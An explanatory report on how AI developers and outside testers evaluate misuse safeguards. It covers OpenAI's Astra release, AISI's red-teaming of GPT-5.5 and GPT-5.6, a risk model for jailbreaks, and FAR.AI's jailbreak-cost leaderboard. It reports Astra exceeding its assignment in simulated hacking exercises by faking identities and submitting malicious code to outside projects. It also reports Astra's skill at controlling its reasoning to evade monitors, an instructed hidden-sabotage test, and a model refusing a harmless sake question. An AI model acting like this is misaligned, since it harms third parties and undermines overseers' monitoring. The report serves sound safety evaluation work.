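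OpenAI also monitors conversations in the product. A fast classifier picks out those about biology or hacking, and a slower model checks them and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI found that the slower model performed about as well as the one used for GPT-5.5, so the improvement in Astra's defences seems to come mainly from Astra's own refusals. OpenAI gives accounts that look risky a stricter version of Astra, and can suspend or ban them.

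Vetted defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, an access programme that relaxes some of the restrictions. With this access, Astra completes 92% of one set of tasks, which involve writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% without it. For these users, OpenAI relies much more on trust than on robustness. It verifies identities and requires individual members to turn on extra account security, but reports no test in which red-teamers tried to join under false pretences or take over a member's account.

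OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for many of its capability tests. For instance, it treats a score of 31% on a set of virology questions as a sign that a model may have reached the High threshold. It gives no numerical thresholds for its jailbreak tests, so outsiders cannot tell what efficacy thresholds Astra had to meet. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, which it rated High for cybersecurity, after finding that its safeguards were also sufficient. Sol refused 79.8% of the same cyber jailbreaks. A lower refusal rate may well be acceptable for a less capable model, but OpenAI does not explain what rate would be too low for either model.

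OpenAI says the safeguards chapter of the system card is a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report, with details that could help attackers left out. The full report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The public summary does not include the recommendation. It also gives no explicit estimate of the residual risk, one of the four things the full report should contain.

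### The rule to halt development

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that is Critical for cybersecurity until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

*Path to Astra* says that safeguards for such a model must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from attacking such systems from start to finish. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" seriously harmful actions that the model takes on its own. It sets these goals without specifying how much effort a jailbreak should take or how many attacks may succeed. The closest thing to a measurable requirement applies to OpenAI's internal research. In its 18 August post, OpenAI set a target of raising an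 alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Neither the announcements leading up to Astra's release nor the system card contains a measurable Critical standard for preventing misuse.

OpenAI could answer that the framework requires it to specify a standard but not to publish one. It did refer to "new safety and security requirements" that it had put in place before restarting the large training run on 28 August, and an internal document may be enough to comply. OpenAI's conduct in the three weeks before the restart is harder to reconcile with the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards,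 as its framework required. But the framework calls for a "halt", and smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it might be, so it is debatable whether the rule already applied. If it did not, the framework lets a developer keep training a model for as long as it is unsure whether the model is Critical.

### The UK institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before release, but it examined a different problem, whether the model would go beyond its assignment. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra exceeded its assignment and attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and then submitting malicious code. When the instructions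 ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In a post on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. This fits poorly with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model yet, although Astra often identified the exercises as possible simulations and may behave differently outside them.

The classifiers were off in this test, so the numbers show what Astra does when nothing intervenes. They don't show whether the released product's safeguards work, or how many of the 60 attacks OpenAI's monitoring would have stopped. A model that often strayed from its instructions could still be safe enough if a monitor caught it every time. The exercise also didn't test jailbreaks, since nobody tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, and even a model that never strayed could be easy to jailbreak. Testing the safeguards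 requires attacking them, as outside testers did with GPT-5.5.

The institute also examined whether OpenAI could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It found that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. These abilities could help a model evade a monitor, but the institute did not test whether Astra could do so. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to commit sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems and hide it. A monitor that saw everything and erred towards raising alarms caught nearly all of the attempts. OpenAI's production monitoring system sometimes failed to give the attempts the top priority that alerts the security team.

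### The promised revision

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. It said it intended to involve outside organisations but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. OpenAI was still relying on the existing framework for its Critical rating when its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September.

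OpenAI's proposals for proving that safeguards work are so far piecemeal. It is working with unnamed industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, an aim it shares with Anthropic. It now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and promised not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit", which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

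## Outside testers: the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

Anthropic and OpenAI arrange most of the attacks on their own safeguards, and each decides what the results mean. Two outside groups, neither of which can stop a release, have tried to provide a common method and some independent measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ranked the safeguards of four released models.

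### Five steps for judging safeguards

In February 2025, AISI published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* and a template of questions for developers to answer, drawing on its own tests of models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's summary of the paper, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what it is assuming. For example, if a usage policy forbids using the model for cyberattacks, AISI would have the developer require that the safeguards prevent such use. This turns a rule for users into a claim about the product that a tester could disprove.

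In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards, which AISI divides into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep dangerous users out. Maintenance safeguards, such as jailbreak bounties and quick patches, keep the protections working as attackers find new methods. AISI leaves out security against theft of the model's weights.

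The third step is to collect evidence by red-teaming the whole system or single components, running fixed sets of prompts, or attacking with automated tools. AISI considers it important that outsiders either gather evidence or assess the developer's. The fourth step is to plan regular retesting, because a safeguard that holds at release may fail against jailbreaks developed later. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. AISI sees value in letting third parties critique this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

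The list is most useful for exposing gaps. For instance, OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra offered much more evidence for its system safeguards than for Daybreak Blue, an access safeguard. But AISI doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so a developer could complete all five steps with weak evidence and declare it sufficient. In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treated this as a problem of finding the right measurements and then setting thresholds on them for a given level of risk.

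### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible answer. Three of the six authors were at AISI. The paper's hypothetical developer wants to show that the expected harm from its AI assistant stays below a chosen threshold, which it might measure in deaths per year.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get the guarded assistant to fulfil them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had got the assistant to fulfil after a given number of hours. Real bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when the system would have banned them and adds a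 time penalty. A separate team helps set the penalty by looking for ways to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The developer then puts these hours into an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the assistant adds. The model needs the chance that a novice succeeds after working for a time *t*, written *p*(*t*), and the distribution of how long novices would be willing to work, written *f*(*t*). The yearly risk is

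*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. Safeguards make attackers spend more hours to get the same help. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 100 hours of work with an unguarded model gives a novice a 3% chance of success, and that getting the necessary answers past the safeguards takes another 50 hours. The same 3% chance now costs 150 hours, and a novice who would give up after 120 never reaches it. The developer calculates *R* for the guarded assistant and subtracts *R* for a world without the assistant. The difference is the risk that the product adds.

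A cruder example, also with invented numbers, shows what happens when a safeguard fails. Suppose that 100 people a year try to build a weapon, and that 1% would succeed unaided and 3% with the model's help. Suppose also that each person gets either all of that help or none.

| Situation | People denied help | Expected successes | Successes the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model exists | 100 | 1.0 | 0 |
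| Model without safeguards | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Safeguards hold | 90 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| A jailbreak spreads | 20 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

When the safeguards hold, the 90 people without help account for 0.9 expected successes and the 10 with help account for 0.3. After the jailbreak spreads, the 20 without help account for 0.2 and the 80 with help account for 2.4. The model now adds eight times as many expected successes, though it hasn't changed.

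For this reason, the hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they simulated a case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because the novices still had long projects to finish.

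Red-teamers can measure how many hours a jailbreak takes. The hardest inputs to know are how many people would try, how long they would persist, how often they would succeed unaided, and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues use expert judgement for these, and the result depends heavily on them. If 1,000 people rather than 100 made the attempt in the example, every figure for successes would be ten times higher. The safeguards would still remove 90% of the risk the model adds, so a developer can estimate that proportion more confidently than the total risk, but it needs the total to compare with its threshold. The 90% figure also assumes that attackers are all alike, when those who get through may well be the most capable.

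It is also hard to predict how many attackers a new jailbreak would reach, and for how long. Anthropic made a prediction of this kind in 2025 when it estimated how often good universal jailbreaks would be public.

The authors describe their version as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally better than no model. They suggest cautious assumptions as a partial remedy, and warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Their method also assumes an attacker needs at least two weeks. They leave faster threats, which probably include some hacking, as an open question.

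### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares its red-teaming of two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort in the newer system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, AISI's Xander Davies put the times at about 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one.

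The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement", but Davies said the 10-minute attack was a public one that his team already knew, so the ratio partly compares looking up a jailbreak with inventing one. It is still good news that the newer system took hours to break, because attackers could no longer rely on the easiest option. But the comparison covers only two systems and one subject, and Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

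He said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, and that times across companies ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours. There has been much less progress in safeguarding models with published weights. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It cautions that a model's willingness to answer is not a direct measure of risk, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

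More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak in a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. The Trends Report, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, attributes the differences in robustness between models mostly to "how much company effort and resource has gone into" the defences. If so, the improvement in biology may not carry over to subjects where companies have put in less effort.

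Expert hours may also become less informative as attackers automate, because the time a person needs to find a jailbreak depends partly on whether they have an automated tool. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI could not check

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had hacking abilities that warranted safeguards against misuse. In AISI's capability tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, though the network lacked active defences. OpenAI's main safeguard blocked dangerous cyber requests from ordinary users but allowed some of them from vetted defenders.

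AISI also tested those safeguards and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), developed a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify whether the final configuration worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

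OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that the final configuration blocked all the verified, serious cyber jailbreaks from its other external red-teaming campaigns, but it does not state that this configuration blocked AISI's. It also does not estimate how long a new jailbreak would have taken after the changes. The last published figure, six hours, is from before the changes.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. He accepted that the new safeguards might work and that monitoring and bans added some protection. But a trusted government tester had been unable to finish its testing, he argued, and OpenAI would have had no obligation to listen to it anyway. This criticism is fair. It seems OpenAI could have corrected a configuration problem before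 a retest, and the system card does not explain why the company did not wait for one.

For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI went through several rounds of testing with AISI, fixing the jailbreaks AISI reported and then letting it attack again. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected more red-teaming to turn up similar ones. This was a different problem from the one Hashim described. AISI had tested the fixes repeatedly, but OpenAI could still release the model despite AISI's unfavourable forecast.

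Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies, and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. This access probably shortened the search, so an equally skilled outsider might need much longer. It also makes the times hard to compare with the seven hours for biology in 2025. The 2026 results provide no evidence that cyber safeguards have made another 40-fold jump.

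The GPT-5.6 tests also weaken an argument Anthropic relied on in 2025, that jailbreaks make a model less useful. AISI's jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after further fixes. Almost all the protection against that attack therefore came from blocking rather than from a loss of skill.

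### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

AISI's published results do not rank companies, and the companies mostly compare their models with their own earlier ones. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. It recommends shared benchmarks and standard reporting of how easily people can bypass a system's safeguards. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is an early attempt at both, for a wider range of threats.

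FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, reports roughly 1,500 resulting attacks. FAR.AI ran them under the same conditions against four models, using harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in one domain. A jailbreak succeeded on a request only if the model's answer complied, served the attacker's actual goal, and covered points on a marking scheme, so an answer that agreed to help and then gave a safety lecture did not count.

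FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. The results come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers tests as of mid-July.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert steering | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
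| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none | none | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none | none | over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok fell to $24. The $14,000 is an estimated lower limit because FAR.AI found no jailbreak whose cost it could measure for those two models. All the figures are costs of searching for jailbreaks with this toolkit, and a jailbreak could sell for quite a different price.

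The gap between the models is too large to be explained by details of the method. Grok and Gemini also held up notably better on biology than on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which fits AISI's finding that robustness depends on where companies put their effort. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly every request that openly stated a malicious purpose, but a jailbreak made those requests almost as easy to get answered as disguised technical questions. This supports the objection to OpenAI's old post-mitigation scores.

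A low price alone doesn't make a model dangerous, because the danger also depends on what the model can do. But FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest of the leading models, because an attacker can choose between them. If a less protected model can give the same dangerous help as Fable 5, Anthropic's stronger safeguards will mostly lead attackers to use that model instead.

The ranking also gives no credit for answering harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would come top. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and passed him to a weaker model. GovAI recommends publishing the rate of such false alarms alongside robustness results, and reporting separately on each major version of a product.

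### The Minimal Standard and its limits

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines a set of common attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that some developers already defend against in their products, so a company that fails cannot claim that the problem is unsolved. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. Failing the standard is strong evidence of poor safeguards, but FAR.AI acknowledges that passing is much weaker evidence of good ones.

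This is mainly because FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal what the safeguards block and adjusts the next attempt. Developers can also train against known techniques until these stop working, without fixing related weaknesses. Even in FAR.AI's limited test, an expert's guidance on which components to combine produced about six times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and 13 times as many for Gemini.

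In the clearest example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI had found them for GPT-5.6 in every round of its tests. The results are compatible because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks and see inside the safeguards, and OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks they reported before FAR.AI's test. Someone who saw only the leaderboard might not realize that testers had ever found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. Despite FAR.AI's result, Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks.

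Gleave and Davies disagree somewhat about defenders' prospects. Davies thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it", because his team has answered each of their improvements with a more sophisticated attack. Gleave spent much of a decade arguing that attackers had the advantage, but now believes that defenders can win when an attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation, because the model has to keep complying for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. He is less hopeful about dual-use work. A company can refuse a wide range of biology questions at a modest cost, but malicious code often resembles ordinary code, and the companies make their money from programming. That may be why AISI was still breaking cyber safeguards within hours.

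Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor FAR.AI is optimistic about safeguards on models with published weights. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break the safeguards on a leading one, and it left these models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

Outside testers also need a way to report their findings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they find, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Companies also respond differently to the reports they receive. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had answered a report of a serious universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as its highest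 priority.
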